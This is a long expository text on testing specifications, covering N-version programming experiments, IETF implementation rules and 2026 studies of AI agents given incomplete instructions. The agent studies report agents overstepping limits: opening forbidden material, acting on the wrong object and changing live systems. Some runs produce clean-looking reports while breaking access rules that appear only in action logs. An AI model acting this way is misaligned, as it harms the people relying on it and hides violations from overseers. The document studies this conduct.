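A log of programmers' questions shows where they noticed gaps in the specification. The largest such log comes from an experiment that NASA sponsored in 1985. *Development of N-Version Software Samples for an Experiment in Software Fault Tolerance* (Lauterbach, 1987) describes how 40 graduate students at four universities worked in pairs for about ten weeks to produce 20 versions of a program for an aircraft instrument that measures acceleration. The specification had 42 pages plus 24 pages of appendices, and its writers had spent a couple of months reviewing it.

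Students sent questions by email, and coordinators sent every question and answer to all the teams. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) includes the proposed rules, which would require the experimenters to log everything and broadcast a correction whenever a question revealed a flaw.

The log contains 242 questions. Of these, 36% revealed ambiguities and 12% revealed errors, which ranged from misprints in equations to missing information. Another 28% came from students who lacked some mathematics or had overlooked an answer in the text, and 2% reported errors that did not exist. The rest concerned design, the test cases or earlier answers. About half the questions therefore revealed a real problem in the specification, though the coordinators counted repeated questions separately.

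Bishop gives a different figure for the same experiment, an average of 150 questions per team, and contrasts it with 11 per team in a later one. But 242 questions from 20 teams make about 12 per team. Bishop's figure may count something else, such as the messages each team received, so the drop from 150 to 11 may be mostly an artefact of counting. *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993) describes the later experiment, in which 15 teams worked on an automatic landing problem. Those teams also had an advantage, because people had already used and revised their specification.

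Logging questions is a test in itself because it finds gaps before there are finished programs to compare, and it identifies the passage at fault. It can also expose the author's own mistakes about what is needed. In one NASA example, a team member pointed out that a table of display symbols had no entry for the letter E. The coordinators replied that the display would never show an E. Another team member then noted that some display modes use hexadecimal numbers, which include E as a digit, and the coordinators accepted an entry for it.

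A count of questions is harder to interpret. Students at one university asked 35 questions, compared with 62 to 79 at each of the others. They worked from the same specification, but they started two weeks late, when many answers were already available. A low count may also mean that students didn't notice the gaps, or that asking was slow.

A specification may remain unclear even after someone asks about it and gets an answer. The NASA instrument has sensors on the four faces of a pyramid, and the program compares the faces in six pairs. When one face is faulty, the three pairs that include it should disagree. One student asked what to do if three pairs disagreed but had no face in common. The coordinators answered that, if this could happen, the program should report that the whole system had failed.

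Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, later found that three of the 20 versions mishandled this case. One of the three recognised it and reported a system failure, as the logged answer required, but Walker and Caglayan counted that as wrong. The coordinators may have corrected their answer in a later message. If they did not, a team could fail the author's test by following the author's answer.

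Five versions from three universities mishandled a related case in which four pairs disagreed. Their programmers had generally assumed that such cases would never occur, so they had little reason to ask about them.

Lauterbach estimates that a trial run with one or two programmers could have avoided half of the questions. The manager could do a trial run with one programmer before she involves three. She should ask the programmer to write down a best guess before she answers each question, because her answers become part of the instructions. Without the guess, she won't know what someone following the instructions with nobody to ask would have done.

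### Knight and Leveson's 27 versions

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson set out to measure how often separate teams make errors on the same inputs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a carefully tested 28th program.

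Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two versions failed together, and on two cases eight did. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. The blog post also reports a similar excess of shared failures when language models wrote the versions.

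Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do.

The specification had been rewritten to remove ambiguities that an earlier team ran into, and Knight and Leveson believed that none of the remaining common faults came from an ambiguity or deficiency in the text. That is a fair judgement if the intended reader knows geometry and numerical analysis. For readers like these students, one more sentence about rounding might have prevented the cosine mistake. The experiment shows that people can share errors even when a text is clear by ordinary standards, but it does not measure how often they share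 a misreading of an unclear one.

Versions can also fail together without sharing any mistake. Suppose a refund program must escalate an order if any of several reasons applies, and no reason applies to 10% of orders. Two programs have unrelated bugs, each of which wrongly finds a reason to escalate 5% of orders. A bug causes a failure only when the order did not already need escalating, so each program fails on 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of orders. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.0025% of orders. They actually do so on 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.025%, which is ten times as many. In general, if P₀ is the share of cases in which no true reason applies, joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as they would be if failures were independent.

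Bishop calls this *error masking* and calculates that it could multiply joint failures ten- or a hundredfold in the missile program, which contains many conditions of this type. But masking can't explain all joint failures. The NASA instrument program has little opportunity for masking, yet its versions contained many near-identical faults, largely because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. On average, groups of three versions still failed a quarter as often as a single version.

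### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programmers were students doing a class project, that the program was small, and that the development process was too casual to count as N-version programming. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams followed stricter rules, and there was only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance testing. The critics conjectured that the same rules would have eliminated most of the faults in the missile programs.

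Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had counted identical faults but had not measured how often versions failed together, which can happen even when their faults are unrelated. They had also isolated their programmers and handled questions the same way UCLA had. All of their correlated failures involved versions from both universities, so contact between classmates could not explain them. The NASA versions also failed the test of independence. They were written under rules close to UCLA's by a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics.

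Knight and Leveson have the better case on their narrow claim that independence did not hold for their problem, because their critics offered no comparable measurement against it. The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces shared faults. Bishop reports that Lyu and He's teams had no faults left from the specification after acceptance testing, although the improved specification may explain that result as much as the process does.

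The dispute also showed that a more detailed specification leaves fewer gaps but makes agreement between the people who follow it weaker evidence that it is right. UCLA's specification was 64 pages and set out algorithms, variables and data structures in detail, whereas the one for the missile program was about six pages and described only what the program must do. Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA versions were practically the same design, so comparing them could reveal little. Likewise, if the manager tells three programmers exactly how to calculate lateness, their programs will agree on it even if her calculation is wrong.

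### The internet's rule on independent implementations

Internet standards have to work for programmers who will never meet their authors. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards in documents called RFCs, therefore made independent implementations a condition of approval. Scott Bradner's RFC 2026, *The Internet Standards Process* (1996), set out three levels of maturity. A specification could usually reach the first without being implemented, but the second required at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked with each other. This requirement applied to every option and feature, and the working group had to remove any that had not been shown to work in two implementations. The group's chair had to document the tests.

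In 2011, RFC 6410, by Housley, Crocker and Burger, merged the top two levels of the IETF standards track. A specification at the merged level still needs two independent implementations that work together, but they must now also be in widespread use. It must have no reported errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement. The IETF no longer requires a formal report on interoperation because it accepts widespread use as sufficient evidence.

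The old and new rules give someone testing a text different evidence. A feature-by-feature report covers options that ordinary traffic may seldom use. Widespread use covers far more situations, but mostly common ones. It also gives developers years to adjust their programs to one another, which does not help a newcomer who has only the text. The condition about reported errors partly makes up for this, because it concerns their effect on a new implementation.

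Implementations can expose contradictions in a specification, as they did with TCP, the protocol that delivers data between computers reliably and in order. TCP lets a sender mark some data as urgent, with a pointer to where that data ends. In one place, the 1981 standard said that the pointer gives the position just after the last urgent byte. Elsewhere, it implied the position of the last urgent byte. Two computers that follow different readings disagree by one byte about where the urgent data ends. In 1989 the IETF declared the second reading correct, but most programmers had followed the first and did not change their software. Linux offers the second reading as an option, off by default, and warns that it may cause trouble with other machines. When Gont and Yourtchenko reviewed implementations for RFC 6093 in 2011, they found that virtually all used the first reading, and the IETF changed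 the standard to match.

The same history shows that programs can interoperate without following their specification. For more than twenty years, computers exchanged urgent data using a shared reading that the standard's official correction had rejected. Connecting two of them would not have revealed this, because both departed from the text in the same way. Someone had to compare the programs with the text to find it.

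The IETF's solution was sensible for a communication protocol, since either position works as long as everyone uses the same one. The manager can't let her followers settle the matter this way, because they might agree on a meaning she didn't intend. If the team writing the refund program and the team writing the accounting program both take "large" to mean above $500, the two programs will exchange records without error while the shop pays out refunds that a supervisor should have seen. Bishop says that relying too heavily on N-version programming may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

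## Experiments with AI agents given incomplete instructions

When teams' programs agree, the teams may all have missed the same gap in the specification, and nobody has a reason to look for it. Experiments with AI agents can start with a known gap. Researchers take a task with complete instructions, remove one piece of information or make it vague, and give the altered instructions to an agent. The files, the answer key and most of the tools stay the same, so any change in the results beyond chance comes from the altered information. The researchers then record whether the agent fails, asks for clarification or guesses. They can also repeat a task thousands of times, which would be impractical with teams of programmers.

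These experiments deliberately omit statements from instructions on a large scale. They show what agents do when a statement is missing, but not how many statements authors forget.

### One task in seven versions

Huang and colleagues applied this design to 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal contains only the file's location and a list of what the agent must not open.

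The researchers ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A program judged completion from the output and the required steps, and compliance from a log of the agent's actions. It used the complete version as the answer key even when the agent had seen only part of it. A run succeeded if it was both complete and compliant.

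| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions omitted the goal, agents left the task undone but broke no rule in 80% of runs. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule.

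The zero in the last row is less dramatic than it looks because agents were scored on rules they had never seen and could follow only through luck or caution. In at least one task, the incomplete instructions also suggested doing what the missing rule prohibited. The complete version of a scheduling task forbids the agent to open a "validation packet", and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, then tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The 4.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents break rules that nobody mentioned.

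The completion figure is more informative, because anyone who checked only whether the agents had finished would have seen no sign that a rule was missing.

Inspecting the finished work might not have helped either. In one task, agents wrote a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve of these reports in two harnesses, half from complete instructions and half from instructions with ambiguous constraints. All twelve were byte-for-byte identical, but in five of the runs the agent had broken the access rules, which was visible only in the log of its actions.

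Context gaps also show up in how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses and which sources it consults. Agents used about 69% more tokens when the context was ambiguous than when the instructions were complete, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness consulted an irrelevant source in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with complete instructions. If the manager's refund agent searches six tables for a delivery date, her instructions may have a gap even if the refund is right.

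One successful run is weak evidence that instructions are sufficient, because it could easily be luck. When the goal was ambiguous, 41.1% of the combinations of task, model and harness finished at least once in three attempts, but only 11.3% finished all three times.

### Acting on the wrong thing

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied a more dangerous kind of work. Their agents looked after software systems, with jobs such as deleting old files, restarting services or undoing a release. Each of the 69 families of tasks is based on a documented accident, security flaw or behaviour of a real tool. Within a family, only the wording of the request varies, along three axes:

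- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- how far the damage from a mistake would spread (two levels)

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The researchers gave these to five combinations of model and harness, with nobody approving individual actions. A program compared the system before and after each run. A run counted as crossing a boundary if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

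The agent crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the detailed results show that share was 27.0% to 46.3%. It is lower because in many runs the agent did nothing and so crossed no boundary.

Uncertainty about the object reduced safety the most. When the prompt identified a single object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, compared with only 8.6% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it. Similarly, if the manager writes "refund Mrs Chen's late order" and Mrs Chen has two, the agent may choose one and close the case.

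Vagueness about the action lowered the safe share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The manager therefore shouldn't expect an agent to take more care over a $5,000 refund than over a $5 one unless her instructions require it.

Gaps in the instructions don't explain all of these errors. Even when the prompt identified a single object, agents crossed a boundary in about a third of the runs in which they acted, though many of those prompts were still vague about the action. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex 5.1 mini, are small and about a year old, so current models may be more careful.

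### When agents ask

The easiest way for an author to learn about a gap in the instructions is for the agent to ask about it, but agents mostly don't. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when the context was missing and 4.9% when the constraints were missing. In the other experiment, the rate of asking ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code.

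Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the object became less certain. Vaguer actions did not have the same steady effect, and greater possible damage made little difference. The researchers suggest that an agent needs something definite to ask about. For example, if it can see three old branches of a code base, it can ask which one to delete. This would also explain why missing constraints prompted so few questions, since an agent that has never heard of fraud reviews has no reason to ask whether an order is under one.

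The harness makes a large difference. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. But the harness that brought out the most questions was not the same for every model:

| Model | Asked in NullClaw | Asked in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.5% | 19.4% |

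Codex 5.1 mini asked the user questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking the user, but they did not test this. The manager therefore can't infer from a test in one harness whether her agent will ask questions in another.

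An agent that leaves a task unfinished does not always ask for information. Of the 141 runs with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left 112 unfinished without breaking any rule. It asked for information in 55 of those 112 runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result with the average for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing, because so few agents asked about them. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question provides all the missing information and that the agent broke no rules before asking.

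Developers can train agents to ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in one test set. Such training would help with a vague word like "large", but it might not help with the missing fraud rule, because the refund line looks complete without it.

### Which omissions matter

Some omissions are harmless, and an author with limited time would like to know which. Pu and colleagues have a model split a task's instructions into small pieces and score each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two questions. *Criticality* is whether the task would fail if the agent used the wrong value, and *guessability* is whether the agent could work out the right one. The priority of a piece is

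criticality × (1 − guessability).

In the manager's instructions, the fraud rule would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The $200 limit would score 0.5 if the agent might find it in a policy file, and the currency would score 0 because every order record shows it.

The researchers then make a piece unavailable in one of three ways. If a task asks for spreadsheet headings in "skyblue (#87CEEB)", they can delete the colour, replace it with "a specific shade of blue", or ask for "an appropriate color". Finally, they run agents on the shortened text several times and let the results decide how much the omission matters:

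- *Outcome-critical*: every run fails.
- *Divergent*: some runs succeed, but the results vary.
- *Benign*: every run succeeds, so the agent can fill in the missing piece.
- *New task*: every run reaches the same result, which is wrong for the original task but right for the shortened text.

Deleting pieces from 13 office tasks produced 233 shortened versions. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 18 were new tasks. Only 15, about 6%, were benign, meaning that agents reliably filled in what was missing. Some of the 146 may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the omission, because even with complete instructions, the models that the researchers compared succeeded at least once in three attempts on only 54% to 69% of the 13 tasks.

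In the 13 office tasks, vague wording did more harm than deletion, with 173 outcome-critical versions compared with 146. Pu and colleagues observed that a phrase such as "the file" often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a blank may make it notice that something is missing. In the 20,160 runs, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information. The two results may be compatible, because Huang and colleagues removed a whole goal or set of constraints in their "missing" versions, whereas the office tasks lost the same one or two pieces under either method. The office comparison used only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, but it suggests that "escalate large refunds" could be riskier than "escalate some refunds", which is so clearly incomplete that an agent might ask which ones.

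Pu and colleagues exclude the new tasks from their benchmark because an agent that completes the shortened task correctly has not failed in any useful sense. This is reasonable for measuring agents, but it removes the gaps most like the missing fraud rule, since her instruction also makes sense without that rule. The benchmark's results on asking for clarification therefore apply to gaps that are easier to notice than hers.

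### What agents gain by asking

To measure how much asking questions helps, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a model that had been given the information removed from the instructions and answered questions only about that. On 100 tasks that required a range of tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded every time with complete instructions, counting the best of three attempts. With information missing, it succeeded on 47% of the tasks without the question tool and 78% with it.

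Agents that had the tool for asking the user questions did not always use it. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The prompt's description of the user also affected how often the agent asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 runs when its prompt described the user as very busy, and 266 when the prompt described the user as waiting to answer and included an instruction not to guess.

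The manager can add a note like the second one to her test. It should prompt the agent to ask more questions, each of which may point to a gap. But she should repeat the test without the note, because an agent that asks while she is watching may guess when it runs overnight.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models under more favourable conditions. They built 100 software projects from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and told the agents to clarify the client's request before writing any code. The agents could ask a simulated client as many questions as they liked. For two models, the researchers also measured how often the software passed every test when the agent could ask no questions and when it received the full requirements.

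| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The numbers in the first column are so low partly because the requests left out details nobody could guess, such as how the client wanted to start the program. Ordinary prompts may leave out less. But even when the two models were told to ask questions and the client always replied, they recovered only 62% and 52% of the performance they had lost to the missing information. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the projects after asking.

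Some of the remaining failures happened because the agents misunderstood the client. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong, depending on the model. An author who answers a follower's question should therefore check what the follower does with the answer.

### Work that looks sound

Gaps in an agent's instructions can be hard to detect from the report it writes, even for a careful reader. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search the web and write long answers with citations. To make the gaps realistic, they looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their own questions after getting a poor answer. The researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues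 then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions.

In most runs, the agents gave no sign of noticing that something was missing. The share of such runs ranged from 46.7% to 97.4%, depending on the agent, the set of questions and what was missing. Agents asked for clarification in at most 18.1% of runs. When they showed that they had noticed but didn't ask, they stated an assumption and carried on.

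When the researchers removed everything they could from the instructions, scores for how well the answers met the original need fell by between 26% and 65%. Citation accuracy did not fall significantly in the two agents for which the researchers could measure it. One question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking that answer's sources would not have shown that it failed to meet the original need.

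One possible remedy is to have the agent report its guesses. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a program and lists the assumptions it made, such as how to treat invalid input. A developer who disagrees with an assumption can change it, and the system rewrites only the affected code. The system is meant for programs that pass their tests but depend on a choice the developer never saw.

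The manager could ask her agent for a similar list after each test order. The list might include "I treated any delivery after the promised date as late", which she would correct at once. But it probably wouldn't include "I assumed that no order is exempt from refunds", since an agent can only list assumptions it notices making.

She would also have to read the list, because a stated assumption can still be wrong. In three of four comparisons by Wen and colleagues, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers by agents that noticed no gap, probably because agents notice the larger gaps.

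### What a trial run can tell the manager

Many authors test a prompt by running it once or twice and seeing whether the agent finishes. The figures from the 48 tasks make it possible to estimate how much they learn. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that her text is complete or that it lacks one kind of information. After a finished run, the probability of a gap is

P(finish | gap) / [P(finish | gap) + P(finish | complete)].

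For a missing goal, this is 13.8 / (13.8 + 77.0), or about 15%. For missing constraints, it is 77.5 / (77.5 + 77.0), or about 50%, the same probability she started with. The researchers also reported how often agents finished all three runs of a task, which was 68.0% with complete instructions, 3.6% without a goal and 67.0% without constraints, so she can repeat the calculation for three finished runs.

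| What the manager sees | Probability that the goal is missing | Probability that constraints are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One unfinished run | 79% | 49% |
| One finished run | 15% | 50% |
| Three finished runs | 5% | 50% |

Her own agent's rates will differ, and a slightly unclear goal would be harder to detect than a missing one. But if a gap in the instructions doesn't change how often the agent finishes, she can't detect it by counting finished runs, no matter how many she counts.

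She can see the same thing on her own orders by removing one piece at a time from the longer instructions she wrote after testing the temporary workers. The table shows what would probably happen.

| What she removes | What the agent might do | What she sees if she checks only for closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| That late orders should get a refund (goal) | stop, ask, or send an apology | open cases, or closed ones with no payment |
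| Where to find the promised delivery date (context) | search other tables, or use the dispatch date | some open cases, and some wrong refunds that look normal |
| The $200 limit, leaving "large" (constraint) | pick its own limit, perhaps $500 | closed cases |
| The ban on refunds under fraud review (constraint) | refund the $40 order | closed cases |

To catch the last two, she needs orders that trigger each rule, and she needs to check what the agent did as well as whether it finished. For the $200 limit, she only has to include a $250 order and check the payment. She would not know the fraud rule was missing, so she could have the harness log every payment the agent makes and every record it opens, then show the log to the people whose rules the agent might have broken, such as the fraud team. Someone responsible for customers' privacy might notice that the agent opened stored card details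 while looking for a delivery date, which breaks a rule that neither the manager nor the fraud team had thought to write down.

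## Disagreement between model outputs as a sign of a gap

Comparing several runs can reveal a gap even if the reader doesn't know the rule that the agent broke, which she would need to know for the agent's log to help. The manager gives the same line and the same orders to a model many times, or to several models, and looks for orders that they handle differently. If some runs refund the order that arrived two days late and others don't, "late" probably has more than one reasonable reading. She then has to decide only how to handle the orders on which the runs differ.

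She should compare results, such as whether the agent paid the refund and how much, because two runs can word an email differently without differing in anything that matters. Each run also needs a new session and a fresh copy of the order database. Otherwise, the database will already show the refund as paid when the second run starts.

### The conflict rate

Yang, Hu and colleagues measure disagreement between programs by the *conflict rate*, the share of pairs that conflict. Two programs conflict if their results differ on at least one test. Among r outputs there are r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so if C of them conflict, the rate is

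C / [r(r − 1)/2].

Five outputs make ten pairs, and the rate depends on how the outputs divide:

| Division of five outputs | Conflicting pairs | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0 | 0% |
| Four against one | 4 | 40% |
| Three against two | 6 | 60% |
| Two, two and one | 8 | 80% |
| All differ | 10 | 100% |

With five runs, a single output that differs from the rest raises the disagreement rate from 0% to 40%, so the rate is only a rough figure for any one text. It also depends on the test cases, because outputs can conflict only on cases that the ambiguity affects.

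Even when the test includes the right order, five runs can easily miss an ambiguity. Suppose that in 80% of runs the agent refunds the order that was two days late, and in the other 20% it refuses. The chance that all five runs agree is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%. With ten runs, it falls to about 11%.

### How much ambiguity raises the rate

Yang, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 programming tasks. For each task, a language model rewrote a clear instruction in four ambiguous ways, giving 5,216 texts. One version has a word with several meanings, one has a phrase with several meanings, one has a sentence with two possible grammatical structures, and one lacks a necessary detail. People spent more than 246 hours checking and revising 1,312 of the rewrites. Each tested model wrote five programs per text, and the researchers ran the programs on the original task's tests.

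The table shows conflict rates for the texts that people checked, from two older benchmarks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that half of all texts are ambiguous. For GPT-4, for example, it is 28.29 / (28.29 + 14.09).

| Outputs compared | Source of tasks | Clear text | Ambiguous text | Chance that the text is ambiguous if two outputs conflict |
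|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder with itself | HumanEval | 5.67% | 22.07% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with itself | HumanEval | 14.09% | 28.29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 with itself | HumanEval | 16.83% | 21.16% | 56% |
| Five models pooled | HumanEval | 30.60% | 36.45% | 54% |
| Five models pooled | BigCodeBench | 51.04% | 57.28% | 53% |

Ambiguity doubled the conflict among GPT-4's own outputs, but it raised conflict in the pooled outputs only slightly, because those already differed often on clear text. Many of those differences were probably plain mistakes. On the clear BigCodeBench tasks, the weakest model, CodeLlama, wrote a correct program only 6% of the time. If two models disagree about a refund, the manager therefore has to find out why before she decides that the line she wrote is at fault. Comparing several outputs from one reliable model gives fewer false alarms.

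Agreement is weak evidence too. If two GPT-4 programs agree, the chance that the text is ambiguous falls only from 50% to about 45%.

The models in this study date from March 2023 to January 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes on clear text, so disagreement between their outputs should be a more reliable sign of a gap in the instructions. But this helps only if they still produce different readings of ambiguous text.

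### When every run settles on the same reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that newer models' outputs often agree even when the instructions are faulty. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 descriptions of 378 short programming tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With ten programs per description, the programs behaved the same in every test for 50% to 73% of the faulty descriptions, depending on the model and the type of fault. The programs agreed and were all wrong for 23% to 55% of the faulty descriptions, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals.

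One of the original tasks was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude returned the largest number every time. The author had wanted the largest whole number, but nobody could have learned this by comparing Claude's answers.

The faulty texts increased average disagreement to nearly three times its level on the original tasks. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is poor evidence that a text is clear.

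More runs help to some extent. With 25 programs per text, 24% to 62% of the faulty texts still showed no disagreement. An author who wants to be 95% confident that any other behaviour has less than a 1% chance of appearing needs about 300 runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for all 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and consider it prohibitive on a large scale. But that is about a dollar per task, so an author with one important prompt could afford it, even if each agent run costs many times more than a short program. However, 300 runs won't reveal an interpretation that the model never uses.

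A model can't choose a reading it has no information about. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has information about only one of the films will give the same answer in every run. On a set of such questions, even the strongest model tested could not reach all the answers the questions allowed. The same applies to the fraud rule, which no model has information about.

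When there is a reference solution to compare against, agreement between models can also reveal a gap. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit of coding benchmarks for requirements that the reference solution meets but the prompt never states. If more than half of the models that pass the official tests skip such a requirement, the audit counts this as a fault in the prompt. That can be a mistake, since models may also skip a requirement that most readers would consider obvious.

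### Asking a model whether the text is ambiguous

Asking a model directly whether a text is ambiguous takes less computation than running it many times. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked models this about both the clear and the ambiguous texts. Most models flagged nearly everything. Their *precision*, the share of flagged texts that really were ambiguous, was around 50%. Flagging every text would have given the same result, since half of them were ambiguous.

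In an extreme case, Claude 3.5 flagged all 164 BigCodeBench texts that lacked a detail, but its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear ones. When a text was ambiguous, models often couldn't identify the problem. For texts with two possible grammatical structures, Claude identified the ambiguous part only 25% of the time.

More recent models are only slightly better. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten Claude and GPT models to find faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station, and compared the answers with those of three human evaluators. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, typically found 33% of the faults, and 48% of its warnings were correct. Random warnings would have been correct about 26% of the time.

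Opus 4.7 typically missed half of the ambiguous requirements and wrongly flagged a third of the unambiguous ones. If half of all texts were ambiguous, about 60% of its ambiguity warnings would be correct. It typically missed half of the incomplete requirements too, though it found all of them in some runs and none in others. The test had only 13 requirements, so each of these shares depends on a few cases. Newer models did not always find more faults. GPT-5 found 47% of them, while GPT-5.5 found 30%.

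Models do much better when asked what the text leaves open. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) used short programming tasks, each with one deliberately open choice. When a model reviewed the instructions along with the finished program and its tests, and was asked where the program might depart from what the author wanted, it named the open choice in 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed only the instructions, it named the choice in all 30. But it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of all the points concerned that choice, so an author would need some way to tell which points matter.

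### Creating the disagreement on purpose

Mitsui has the model produce the disagreement deliberately, whereas TiCoder, described earlier, depends on candidate programs that happen to differ. For each open point, the model writes two programs that differ only on that point, then looks for an input on which their results differ. For example, one program for the volume of a sphere might reject a radius of −2, while the other returns −33.51. The author sees both results and chooses one.

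Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that exposed the planted choice in 37 of 40 tasks. After stricter checks that the input was usable and concerned the right choice, the count was 34 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for GPT-5.5. In one of the failures, the input exposed a bug in a reference program instead. Ordinary tests were much less likely to reach the choice. Of 600 test suites that models wrote for the same tasks, 43% had no test that could distinguish the two readings.

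For the refund line, the model might write one version that refunds any delay and another that allows three days' grace, then show the manager an order that arrived two days late. It might also list "Are any orders exempt from refunds?" as an open point, which could remind her of the fraud rule. Mitsui's results don't show how likely this is, because the planted choices concerned small programs and were ones a model had thought of.

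The manager can keep each order and her decision as a test for later versions of the text. Mitsui describes a conflict between two apparently unrelated rules, one requiring a program to preserve the type of number it received and the other requiring it to reject invalid input. Given these rules and ten others, Claude and GPT-5.5 wrote programs that rejected 3.5 as invalid, though the author had recorded that it should be accepted. Neither model found this conflict in five attempts when asked to look for conflicts by reading the rules, but running the saved example exposed it immediately.

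### Translating requirements into logic

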